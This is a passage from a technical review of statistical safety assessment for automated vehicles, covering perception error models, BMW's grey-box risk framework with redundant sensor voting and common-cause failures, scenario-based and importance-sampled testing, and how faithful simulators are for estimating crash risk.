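P is the failure probability in service, f is the failure probability within the scope, and s is the share of uses outside the scope. The estimate of s comes from fleet data and expert judgement, and grows over time as the roads change. To meet a target of P ≤ 0.002 with s = 0.0005, f must be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. If s reached 0.002, even a flawless test could not show that the component meets the target.

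The correction makes the test harder to pass. Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% confidence and assume a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs. To pass, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs without the correction, or fewer than about 106 with it.

Wrong labels can be treated similarly. The following bound is a simple illustration, not the formula of Kläs and colleagues. Suppose the annotators overlooked 0.05% of the stop signs, which therefore never entered the test set. These signs are probably the hardest to see, and in the worst case the component misses them all. The failure rate on the remaining signs must then be at most about 0.0010, which allows about 64 misses. If annotators instead label an image "stop sign" when it doesn't contain one, a correct component looks worse than it is.

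### Where the models break

An error model's accuracy depends on which conditions it includes. The model fitted to nuScenes uses the same error statistics for a pedestrian in heavy rain as for one in sunshine, because it does not include weather. Developers can add conditions, but each addition divides the data further. Twelve sectors, ten rings and four levels of visibility already make 480 combinations. Adding three kinds of weather, by day and by night, would make 2,880, most with few examples or none.

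The models by Piazzoni's team and by Innes and Ramamoorthy also leave out false detections, because they calculate errors only for objects that exist. A simulation with either model will therefore never show a car braking hard for a pedestrian who is not there.

Errors in the reference data can make the measured perception error too large or too small. If the label and the perceived position have independent errors of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, their difference is typically 0.5 m, which overstates the perception error. But if the annotator and the detector both miss a pedestrian who is hard to see, the comparison records no error. Reference data recorded from drones avoids some of these shared misses because it shows the scene from a different angle.

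An error model applies to only one version of the network, so developers have to fit it again after every retraining. Replaying stored recordings through the new network and reusing their labels takes much less work than driving the miles again. The network must not have trained on these recordings. If developers keep choosing new versions by their results on the same recordings, the measured errors will gradually become smaller than the errors on the road.

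## How do component measurements become a risk estimate for the vehicle?

A perception error model can describe how often a camera misses a stopped car. To estimate the vehicle's risk, engineers also need to know how often it meets a stopped car, whether the other sensors miss it too, and what injuries follow. Grey-box assessment combines these measurements in a model of the parts and how they interact. It needs much less data than a test of the whole vehicle, but only if the model describes those interactions correctly.

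The framework that Werling and colleagues published in March 2025 is a detailed example. The four authors work at BMW, the safety consultancy exida, Eracons and the Technical University of Munich. BMW used the framework to develop and release the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

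### A budget for one blocked lane

The acceptance criterion, called a positive risk balance, requires injuries at each level of severity to occur less often per hour with the system on than with human drivers. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe injury or worse is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. BMW tightens this limit with a safety factor. The comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

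Engineers then list hazard scenarios, the traffic situations in which a wrong response by the car could hurt someone. For brief situations, they calculate

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong response) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Some hazards need no countermeasure. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted and one collision in ten caused severe injury, the rate of severe injury would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept. In another case, the sensors could not plausibly make automatic lane changes safe enough, so the engineers drop that function.

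In the main example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, the vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car must brake. According to fleet data, this happens once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted and one collision in ten were fatal, this scenario would cause 0.002 deaths per hour. The engineers allow at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this scenario, so the car may fail to respond in at most 1 in 2 million encounters.

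Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2). An estimate of 1 in 2 million would therefore require about 2 million encounters without a failure, which would take 100 million hours of ordinary driving. Restaging the scenario that often on a test track is also impractical. Even with that many encounters, the estimate would be an average over the possible failure probabilities, not an upper limit. An assessor who initially treated all values as equally likely would be only 63% sure that the true probability was below 1 in 2 million. By the test-length formula for driving records, 95% confidence would require about 6 million encounters without a failure.

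### Three sensors and a vote

The proposed solution is a redundant design in which camera, radar and lidar each have their own tracking network, trained on separate data, and their own safety-distance check. The car brakes hard if at least two of the three channels request it, so a missed obstacle or false detection in only one channel cannot prevent or cause hard braking. These channels act as a backup to a "comfort channel", which normally drives the car.

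Suppose the engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with a pedestrian, and the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The formula above gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for the first three, which count a miss by all three sensors three times. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take roughly 100,000 stops without a failure, so the grey-box method needs about a hundredth of the data. That entire reduction comes from assuming that the sensors miss independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for "this first analysis".

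Even this result is about 22 times too high for the blocked lane, where the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Three equally good, independent sensors would meet that limit if each had a failure probability of about 1 in 2,450. About 2,450 encounters without a miss would support that estimate for each sensor, which is a practical number of track tests.

### If 1% of failures strike all three

A common-cause failure is a single condition that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Suppose a typical sensor misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, and 1% of those misses come from a condition that makes all three sensors miss. That condition adds 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the vote's failure probability, bringing the total to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the original estimate.

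Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem of shared failures. If the car braked whenever any one sensor detected the pedestrian, three independent sensors would all miss with a probability of only 6 × 10⁻⁹. The shared condition would raise that to 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 3,000 times as high. Better sensors help, but shared failures then make up a larger fraction of the remaining risk. If every sensor became ten times as reliable under the original voting rule and the shared portion stayed at 1%, the probability of a miss from independent failures would fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, while the probability from shared failures would fall only to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

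A single condition could plausibly cause more than one component to fail. Werling and colleagues report that both radar and lidar software sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background. A slippery road can also defeat a fail-safe design. If the car loses grip while steering and the system responds by braking to a stop, the brakes lack grip too.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and finds it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar still measures distance. But calibration faults can shift the object positions reported by several sensors while each sensor appears healthy, and software faults can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. Using a different kind of sensor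 gives little protection against a fault in the clock or coordinate system that all the sensors share.

### Why separate development is not enough

Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a vote among the outputs decides the result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. Programmers who had similar training or used the same reference material tended to misread the specification in the same way.

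A theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee explains why separate teams are not enough. Some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Only the first term on the right would remain if every input were equally hard. The same reasoning applies to networks trained on separate data, because a pedestrian in dark clothing is hard for any network that uses a camera. The paper also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still give useful gains even when their failures are not independent.

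Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much less testing redundant perception subsystems would need if they failed independently, and then checked whether neural networks do. Suppose perception may cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Testing a single system to that standard at 95% confidence takes about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. If two independent subsystems can each detect a hazard alone, separate tests of about 261,000 kilometres each are enough, which reduces the total distance by a factor of about 28,700.

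The networks' errors were far from independent. On small images of characters and everyday objects, the errors had a correlation close to 0.60 even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still did not achieve the full saving.

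The figure of 0.60 does not transfer to a car, because these were toy tasks and a radar differs from a camera much more than one view of a digit differs from another. It does show how strongly the failures of separately trained models can still be correlated. When failures are rare and equally frequent, their correlation is roughly the fraction that is shared, so the 1% in the voting example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

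In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye assumed only that two sensing subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts. They also argued that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. In the voting example, c is about 6. If the sensors became ten times as reliable and still shared 1% of their failures, c would rise to about 51. A value of c measured on one generation of sensors may therefore be too low for the next.

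### How could engineers test for independence?

The 1,000 encounters in the example are too few to rule out a shared condition with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which has only a 2% chance of appearing in them. Ruling it out with 95% confidence by counting joint misses would take about 150,000 encounters, more than the whole-car test that the voting design was supposed to avoid would need.

Engineers can get more information by provoking failures. On a track they can add spray, glare and low contrast until the camera misses, say, 20% of pedestrians, which gives about 300 camera misses in 1,500 runs. If the radar and lidar never both miss the pedestrian in those 300 runs, the engineers can be 95% confident that both do so in fewer than 1% of camera misses. This result applies only to the conditions they created.

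Engineers can also compare detection distances, which every run provides for each sensor, even when nothing fails. After accounting for known influences such as speed, they can check whether the sensors still tend to detect late in the same runs. With 1,000 runs, a correlation above about 0.06 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But a condition that disables all three sensors once in 50,000 encounters would probably not occur in any of those runs.

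Calibration and timing faults are easier to test directly, because engineers can shift the coordinates or delay the data and see which channels fail. After release, they can use logs to find objects that one or two channels missed and another tracked, but not objects that all three missed, unless a collision followed or there is an independent record of the scene.

These tests can put an upper limit on shared failures, but they cannot prove that there are none. A cautious risk estimate would use that upper limit. Werling and colleagues mention standard models with a parameter for shared failures, but warn that the parameter is hard to estimate because failures are so rare.

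In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods proposed for reducing road testing. The car supplier Continental funded the study. They found that all the methods had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests in real traffic.

### Finding the conditions that matter

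The BMW framework deals with common causes mainly by identifying them and including them in the model. It starts with factor screening, in which specialists list the conditions that might affect each sensor and test drivers vary those conditions on a track.

The choice of experiments can change which effects engineers find. In one example, engineers study four influences on detection distance: how far the stopped vehicle is offset, how far it is turned, the automated car's speed, and rain. They first change one condition at a time, in 100 runs, and find that turning the stopped vehicle has no clear effect. They then test all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each, and find that turning it does have a clear effect.

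Werling and colleagues generated this data from a known formula, in which turning the vehicle makes no difference at 8 m/s but a large difference at 17 m/s. The first experiment turned the vehicle only at 8 m/s, so it could not show the effect at 17 m/s. The second experiment also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower, with four fewer runs.

For the next step, dependence analysis, the engineers draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each condition to whatever it affects and a probability distribution at every point. In the blocked-lane network, speed, offset and orientation all influence the three detection distances. These distances help determine the collision speed, which determines the chance of injury together with the vehicles' masses. A weak influence has to stay in the network if it affects several sensors, because it can still make them fail together.

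In this network, the three sensors are independent once speed, offset and orientation are fixed. The network can therefore represent late detection by all three at high speed. But if a condition missing from the network affects all three, the network will underestimate how often they fail together.

Engineers then fit the distributions to data. Data from a customer fleet show how often each traffic condition occurs, track tests show how the new sensors perform, and accident records link collision speed to injury. In the example, 72% of the blocking vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks. The known conditions explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of one sensor's detection distance, and engineers model the rest as random noise.

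### A simulated risk seven times over the limit

In each run of the stochastic simulation, the computer draws a set of conditions and three detection distances. Braking begins when the second sensor detects the obstacle, so the middle distance determines the outcome. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the sensors detect the stopped vehicle at 40 m, 22 m and 18 m. The car then reacts at 22 m. With a delay of half a second and a control error of 0.5 m, it has about 13 m left for braking. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 35 km/h. (The distances, the delay and the control error are invented for this illustration.)

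Werling and colleagues ran 100,000 such simulations of their example. The average probability of severe injury or worse was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios combined. The interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, so more runs would narrow it but would not correct a wrong assumption about the sensors.

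A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this case, the car's speed contributed most, because at higher speed the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. More accurate braking control would have made little difference. The engineers rejected a lower speed limit for the whole system because it would have made the function available much less often. They also kept the filtering that delays detection, because it prevents false braking.

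In the fleet data, vehicles stopped partly in the car's lane because the next lane was congested. The engineers therefore chose a better option, which was to cap the difference between the car's speed and that of neighbouring traffic. They set the cap to keep the risk within the overall budget, but they do not report the new estimate.

The simulation covers errors in perception and control, but not programming mistakes. For programming mistakes, Werling and colleagues rely on the development practices of ISO 26262, because they see no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. BMW plans to analyse every emergency stop in the fleet after release, and to switch the system off on stretches of road with unexpected clusters of incidents.

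Dependence between component failures doesn't always raise the total risk much. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a driving policy that fails more often after a perception failure. In one experiment, a perception failure raised the policy's failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, but perception failures were so rare that the policy's ordinary failures still dominated. This result depends on the inputs, which were chosen rather than measured. If perception missed one hazard in 100,000 and the car always hit what it missed, those misses would cause failures at ten times the ordinary rate of 10⁻⁶.

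### exida's study of vehicles that cut in

The consultancy exida applied a similar method to vehicles that cut in front of an automated car on a motorway. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, a preview of a 2024 conference, describes the study. exida built a simple physical model of the manoeuvre and asked how well a car would have to perform to be safer than human drivers. It did not try to explain the driving software.

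The target came from German accident statistics for 2014 to 2019, which gave 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths and 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour of motorway driving, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h. exida added 15% of the serious injury rate to the death rate to cover possible later deaths, then subtracted 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware failures. It set a provisional limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for cut-ins, about 4% of the result. The adjustment for later deaths may be too large, because German statistics already count people who die within 30 days of a crash.

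exida put the traffic conditions, the car's performance and the severity of a crash into a Bayesian network and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every variable many times. It then tested the hypothesis that the automated car was no safer than human drivers. Over the full range of conditions, it could not reject this hypothesis, and the car was far from meeting the target. When exida restricted the most dangerous variables, it could reject the hypothesis with a p-value below 10⁻³⁴.

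That very small p-value doesn't give similar certainty about a real car, because it too accounts only for randomness in the simulation. The simulation's inputs were "experience-based distributions", because car makers had not released their fleet data for publication. The study is therefore better evidence that a restriction can change the conclusion than that any particular system is safe.

exida proposes a traffic monitor to enforce the restriction. The monitor would observe neighbouring lanes and estimate how often vehicles cut in, at what speed difference and with how much time before a collision. If these values left the range that the safety case assumes, the car would alert the driver and fall back to supervised driving. BMW's cap on the speed difference between lanes uses the same kind of information but slows the car instead. A monitor that hands control back has to recognise dangerous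 traffic well before a vehicle cuts in, since a driver who is watching a film needs time to take over. Its own errors would also have to go into the model.

Even with restricted traffic, exida found no evidence that designs with little sensor diversity, or with a high potential for common-cause failures, could meet the target.

### The breakdown that ISO/PAS 8800 takes for granted

ISO/PAS 8800 starts after all this work is done. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and other targets that each AI component can meet. They argue that this has not happened for Level 3 systems. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it, and only mentions essential methods such as stochastic simulation. Nolte and colleagues also find that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the system-level analyses and requirements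 as given.

In the voting example, three independent sensors could each fail once in about 2,450 encounters and still meet the blocked-lane limit of 1 in 2 million. If 1% of their failures were shared, each could fail only about once in 20,000. Deriving the camera's target from the vehicle's target therefore requires knowing how the camera's failures coincide with those of the radar and lidar, and testing the camera alone cannot measure that.

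The framework therefore lets the component targets change during development. Engineers start with a provisional budget for each scenario and simulate the design with the measurements they have. They then improve the design, gather more data or move part of the budget to another scenario. This needs more cooperation than sending a supplier a specification, because new data about one sensor can change what the others have to achieve.

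### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can usefully check the framework's logic and arithmetic. In one example, the paper prints the three sensor failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, although the counts give 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻³. The vote would appear to meet the blocked-lane limit with the misprinted values, but it misses the limit by a factor of 22 when the correct ones are used.

Readers cannot check the risk of the actual product because Werling and colleagues do not publish the real failure rates, the evidence for independence or the final risk estimate. They report that field monitoring shows the Personal Pilot L3 operating within expected norms, but give no figures. BMW's use of the framework shows that a company can complete such an assessment and release the product, but not that its estimate was accurate.

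BMW has since stopped offering the system, which it had sold for about two years as an option in the 7 Series, for €5,110 in Germany. After its annual conference in March 2026, the company confirmed that the updated model would not have it. *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (BMWBLOG, 2026) quotes BMW as saying that demand was too low for a profit. *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* (auto motor und sport) lists extensive validation and monitoring among the system's costs, alongside lidar and more powerful computers, and contrasts these costs with the system's narrow range of use. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that the option was still missing from the updated 7 Series, although BMW was continuing to develop the technology.

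## What do scenario tests and simulation add?

BMW's simulation of the blocked lane ran 100,000 variations of one situation. Scenario-based testing applies this approach to other driving situations. Testers stage situations that the car might not handle, in a simulator, on a track or on the road, instead of waiting for them to occur. A simulator can repeat a dangerous cut-in thousands of times without hurting anyone. Whether the results support a risk estimate depends on how the testers choose the situations and how closely the simulator matches the road.

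### A cut-in at four levels

Zhao and colleagues list four levels at which engineers describe scenarios. The entries for the cut-in below are invented.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | A slower car changes lanes in front of the automated car |
| Abstract | Machine-readable terms | Vehicle B, in the lane to the left, moves into vehicle A's lane ahead of A |
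| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Gap 5 to 60 m, B slower by 0 to 15 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap 20 m, B slower by 10 m/s |

In the concrete case, the automated car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder to avoid a collision, even if it reacts at once. With a gap of 10 m, it would need 5 m/s².

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, also describe a cut-in by its gap and speed difference alone, which is enough because they assume that the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react. For the tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset to find which combinations of gap and speed difference occur in real traffic.

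A fuller description would add rain, light, road surface and vehicle type. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios, but with five values each they give only 15,625. A tester who ran either set could claim full coverage. Zhao and colleagues see this arbitrariness as one reason coverage is a weak rule for deciding when to stop testing.

### Why full coverage leaves the risk unknown

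Coverage measures which situations the testers have tried, but not how often the car will encounter them. The probability of failure per scenario (pfs) depends on those frequencies, as in the day and night example.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills. The car collided in 71% of the tests where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, and in 2.6% of the unprotected left turns. Suppose that conflicts as hard as the tested ones arise once every 10,000 miles for straying vehicles and once every 100 miles for left turns. Left turns would then cause more than three times as many crashes, despite their much lower collision rate in the tests.

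The score within a class also depends on which cases the testers pick. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues rank cases by how hard the car must brake compared with human drivers in real cut-ins. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the hard ones more densely. Autoware passed all 36 cases, each run three times. The researchers aim for 95% confidence, but their calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. That assumption needs separate support, such as a proof about the conditions between the tested ones. If they had drawn the 36 cases at random from real cut-ins, passing them all would show only that the failure probability was below about 8%, at 95% confidence.

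In a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) questions a more basic assumption, that a car which copes with difficult scenarios needs no testing on easy ones, and says he knows of no justification for it. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme limited to extreme cases could therefore miss most of the crashes, though the finding doesn't show that ordinary driving is riskier per mile, because most driving is ordinary.

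Zhao and colleagues would base the decision to stop testing on how much remaining risk assessors will accept. This makes sense, but testers then need a risk estimate before they can tell whether they have finished.

### Do chosen tests find more faults than random ones?

Testing is also used to find faults so that developers can fix them. Zhao and colleagues compare two strategies for finding faults, using a model from software engineering. They treat road miles as random tests, since the car meets scenarios in their natural proportions. Scenario-based testing divides the ODD into classes and chooses tests from each.

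In the simplest version, the car has one fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. If a test triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely and introduce no new one. After t random tests, the expected pfs is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

If the testers instead run tᵢ tests in class i, and each test there reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected pfs is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

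When the fault is equally easy to trigger in every class, chosen tests outperform ordinary driving only if they trigger it more often (d > q). When the fault lies in a single class, the result depends on how common that class is. Suppose, for example, that the fault affects 1 in 10,000 real scenarios and the testers spread 10,000 tests evenly over 100 classes. They draw scenarios within the faulty class in their natural proportions.

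| Faulty class's share of real scenarios | Fault survives random tests | Fault survives tests spread by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 37% | 90% |

Tests spread by class are far better at finding a fault in a rare class, because they visit that class ten times as often as real driving would. They do worse when the fault lies in a common class, because they spend most of their effort elsewhere. Neither method always wins. (On the common class, a sentence in the paper has scenario-based testing giving the lower pfs, but its own derivation gives the higher one.)

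Assuming a perfect repair is more reasonable for a programming error than for a trained network. After retraining, a network's expected pfs could be higher than either formula gives.

The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Adams of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every 5 years prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand of these, so a team that finds many faults through unusual scenarios may have hardly improved the car.

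This comparison assumes that the failures are equally harmful, and that assumption matters a great deal for cars. Driving day and night for 5,000 years at RAND's 25 mph would cover about 1.1 billion miles. A dozen bugs that each caused one death every 5,000 years of driving, on average, would together roughly match the American death rate of 2013. Developers who want to prevent deaths therefore can't ignore rare faults, and they need to know how harmful each one is as well as how rare.

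### Staging the dangerous cut-ins more often

Importance sampling, which Innes and Ramamoorthy used to make perception errors more frequent, can do the same for dangerous traffic. The tester draws n scenarios from an altered distribution q(x) instead of the real one, P(x), and corrects each result with a weight:

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × sum of [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × C(xᵢ)

C(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. (Here q(x) is a distribution, unrelated to the fault frequency q above.)

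Suppose 1 in 1,000 cut-ins is tight, and the car crashes in 2% of the tight ones and none of the others. The true crash probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ per cut-in. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would see about ten tight cut-ins and probably no crash. If the tester makes half the runs tight, about 100 of the 10,000 will end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million runs for the same precision.

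The weights become a problem in heavy traffic. Ten vehicles that each make a choice every second for a minute make 600 choices, and the weight of the run is the product of 600 ratios. If each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, a few runs get very large weights and dominate the result. By the usual measure, 10,000 such runs have an effective sample size of about 26. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing only the most threatening vehicle's choices, and only at critical moments. All other vehicles behave naturally, so their ratios are 1. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles. About 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. In a simulation of motorway driving, the method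 cut the required testing by several orders of magnitude.

### A wrong share and a missed failure

Reweighting gives an accurate crash probability only if P(x) is accurate. If the tester assumes that 1 in 1,000 cut-ins is tight but the real rate is 3 in 1,000, the tester will calculate a crash probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the true value is 6 × 10⁻⁵.

A change in the operational profile can outweigh the evidence from accident-free driving. Popov gives an example with five kinds of operating condition, in which a car drives 100 miles without an accident but meets one risky condition much more often than expected. With his inputs, the expected accident probability rises from about 2.3 to 3.0 per 1,000 miles because the new mix of conditions is riskier, even though the estimate for each condition improves. An assessor who counts only miles and accidents would miss this increase.

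A missed failure region can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps when a white trailer moves in under a low sun. The true crash probability is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times the original figure. There is a 61% chance that the 5,000 ordinary runs include no such crash, in which case the estimate stays near 2 × 10⁻⁵. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate by 2 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling is still correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong even when its interval is narrow. The failure will never appear if the tester doesn't sample ordinary cut-ins or the simulator can't reproduce glare.

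### 3,500 laps of a simulated town

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, in one of the fullest demonstrations of accelerated testing. The car drove laps through junctions and roundabouts among other vehicles, which usually behaved like human drivers but each had some probability of ignoring a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The researchers used importance sampling to make the most dangerous vehicle do this more often.

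About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that no predefined scenario contained. When another vehicle entered a small roundabout in a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu's team reported it.

The estimate covers only part of the driving software, because the researchers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but this is partly because Liu and colleagues tuned the drivers' mistakes to reproduce real crash types. The experiment also barely tests the acceleration method. At Autoware's estimated rate of one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would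 produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The method is needed mainly for cars as safe as human drivers, which would take about 33 million miles to crash 100 times, and the experiment did not include such a car.

### Traffic learned from data

Researchers increasingly train networks to generate the traffic around the car. *AutoWorld* (2026), for example, presents a simulator that learns how several road users move together. The simulator achieved the best scores on a range of realism measures, and its collision figure was 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. This is a large improvement, but real drivers crash only a few times in a million miles. A simulator can reproduce everyday driving well and still be useless for estimating crash rates, because crashes have almost no effect on the average score.

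*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* tests its learned simulator against a more relevant standard by comparing the rate, type and severity of simulated crashes with real crash statistics. It also warns that people may drive differently around an automated car. If they do, even a perfect model of traffic among human drivers would give a biased estimate.

Crashes are harder to imitate. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), 22% of generated crashes showed an emergency response, compared with 32% of real crashes. Without examples retrieved from real crashes, the share fell to 12%. If simulated drivers try to avoid collisions less often than real ones, the simulator will probably overstate the crash rate.

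World models, which generate possible futures from a recorded scene, can have the opposite fault if their training data contain few accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a model that generated a collision in 86% of futures starting half a second before a real accident, compared with 8% for routine clips from the same source and at most 1% on nuScenes. The model distinguishes dangerous scenes from routine ones, which is useful for choosing between possible paths. But even 1% could be far too high for estimating risk, because it would mean a collision every 10 km if each future covered 100 m of driving.

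### Judging a simulator by its risk estimates

Realistic images and plausible traffic don't guarantee a correct failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose "risk estimation fidelity", which compares the pfs estimated in simulation, θₛ, with the pfs estimated from real driving, θᵣ. A simulator passes if

P(|θₛ − θᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. In their invented example, the failure is a near miss, ε is 0.02 and the required confidence is 95%.

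| Source of data | Near misses | Estimated pfs | Probability of a difference below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 0.034 | |
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| First simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 0.029 | Just over 95% |

More runs reduce the random error but not the simulator's bias, so the developers eventually have to improve the simulator. Once it passes, they run 50,000 scenarios and get a 95% interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298.

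That interval describes the simulator. The tolerance allows the road value to differ by another 0.02, which raises the upper limit for the road to about 0.05. The 500 road scenarios alone give almost exactly the same upper limit, so in this example the 50,000 simulated runs add very little to a cautious claim. A useful tolerance has to be small compared with the risk, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases. Developers who keep adjusting a simulator against the same 500 scenarios may also fit it to chance features of that sample.

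A simulator can match the real total but get its causes wrong. For example, it might produce too many near misses at night and too few in rain, and its estimate would then be wrong if the car moved to a wetter city. Zhao and colleagues also note that the measure treats errors in both directions alike, although missing a real hazard is much worse than simulating one that doesn't exist.

The measure is weakest for serious crashes. A good car will have none in 500 road scenarios, and a simulator that cannot produce crashes will have none either, so the simulated and road results will agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues call the measure a first step in one version of their paper. That description fits better than the one in the abstract of the accepted conference version, which presents the measure as making simulation-based safety claims "statistically defensible". They argue that to trust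 a simulator about rare crashes, assessors also need evidence about its physical models and how well its developers built it. They leave the Bayesian method for combining that evidence with test results to future work.

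## What changes when one network drives from camera to steering?

Liu's team could test Autoware's planning without its perception because the two parts exchange a list of objects. An end-to-end driving model is a network, or a jointly trained set of networks, that maps sensor data to a planned path or driving commands. Some of these models have no such list. Without it, engineers can still count how often the whole car fails, but they lose many of the component measurements that make a grey-box risk estimate practical.

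Using one network to drive from camera to steering predates modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to ALVINN, an early network that converted road images into steering commands. PilotNet later learned to steer real cars by imitating human drivers. A known weakness of imitation is that errors can compound once the network strays from the path a human would take, because it then encounters views that are rare in its training data.

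Most newer models plan a path and leave conventional software to follow it. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if its training optimises the whole chain for the final driving action or path. Their definition covers both networks that go directly from camera to steering and networks that also output detected objects and lanes along the way, although the two are very different for assurance.

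### Without an object list

Suppose a fully direct network passes too close to a cyclist. It may have missed the cyclist, misjudged the distance or treated a narrow gap as wide enough. Engineers could usually tell which from a conventional system's logs, but the direct network outputs only the path. They cannot fit a perception error model to it because it outputs no perceived objects to compare with the real ones.

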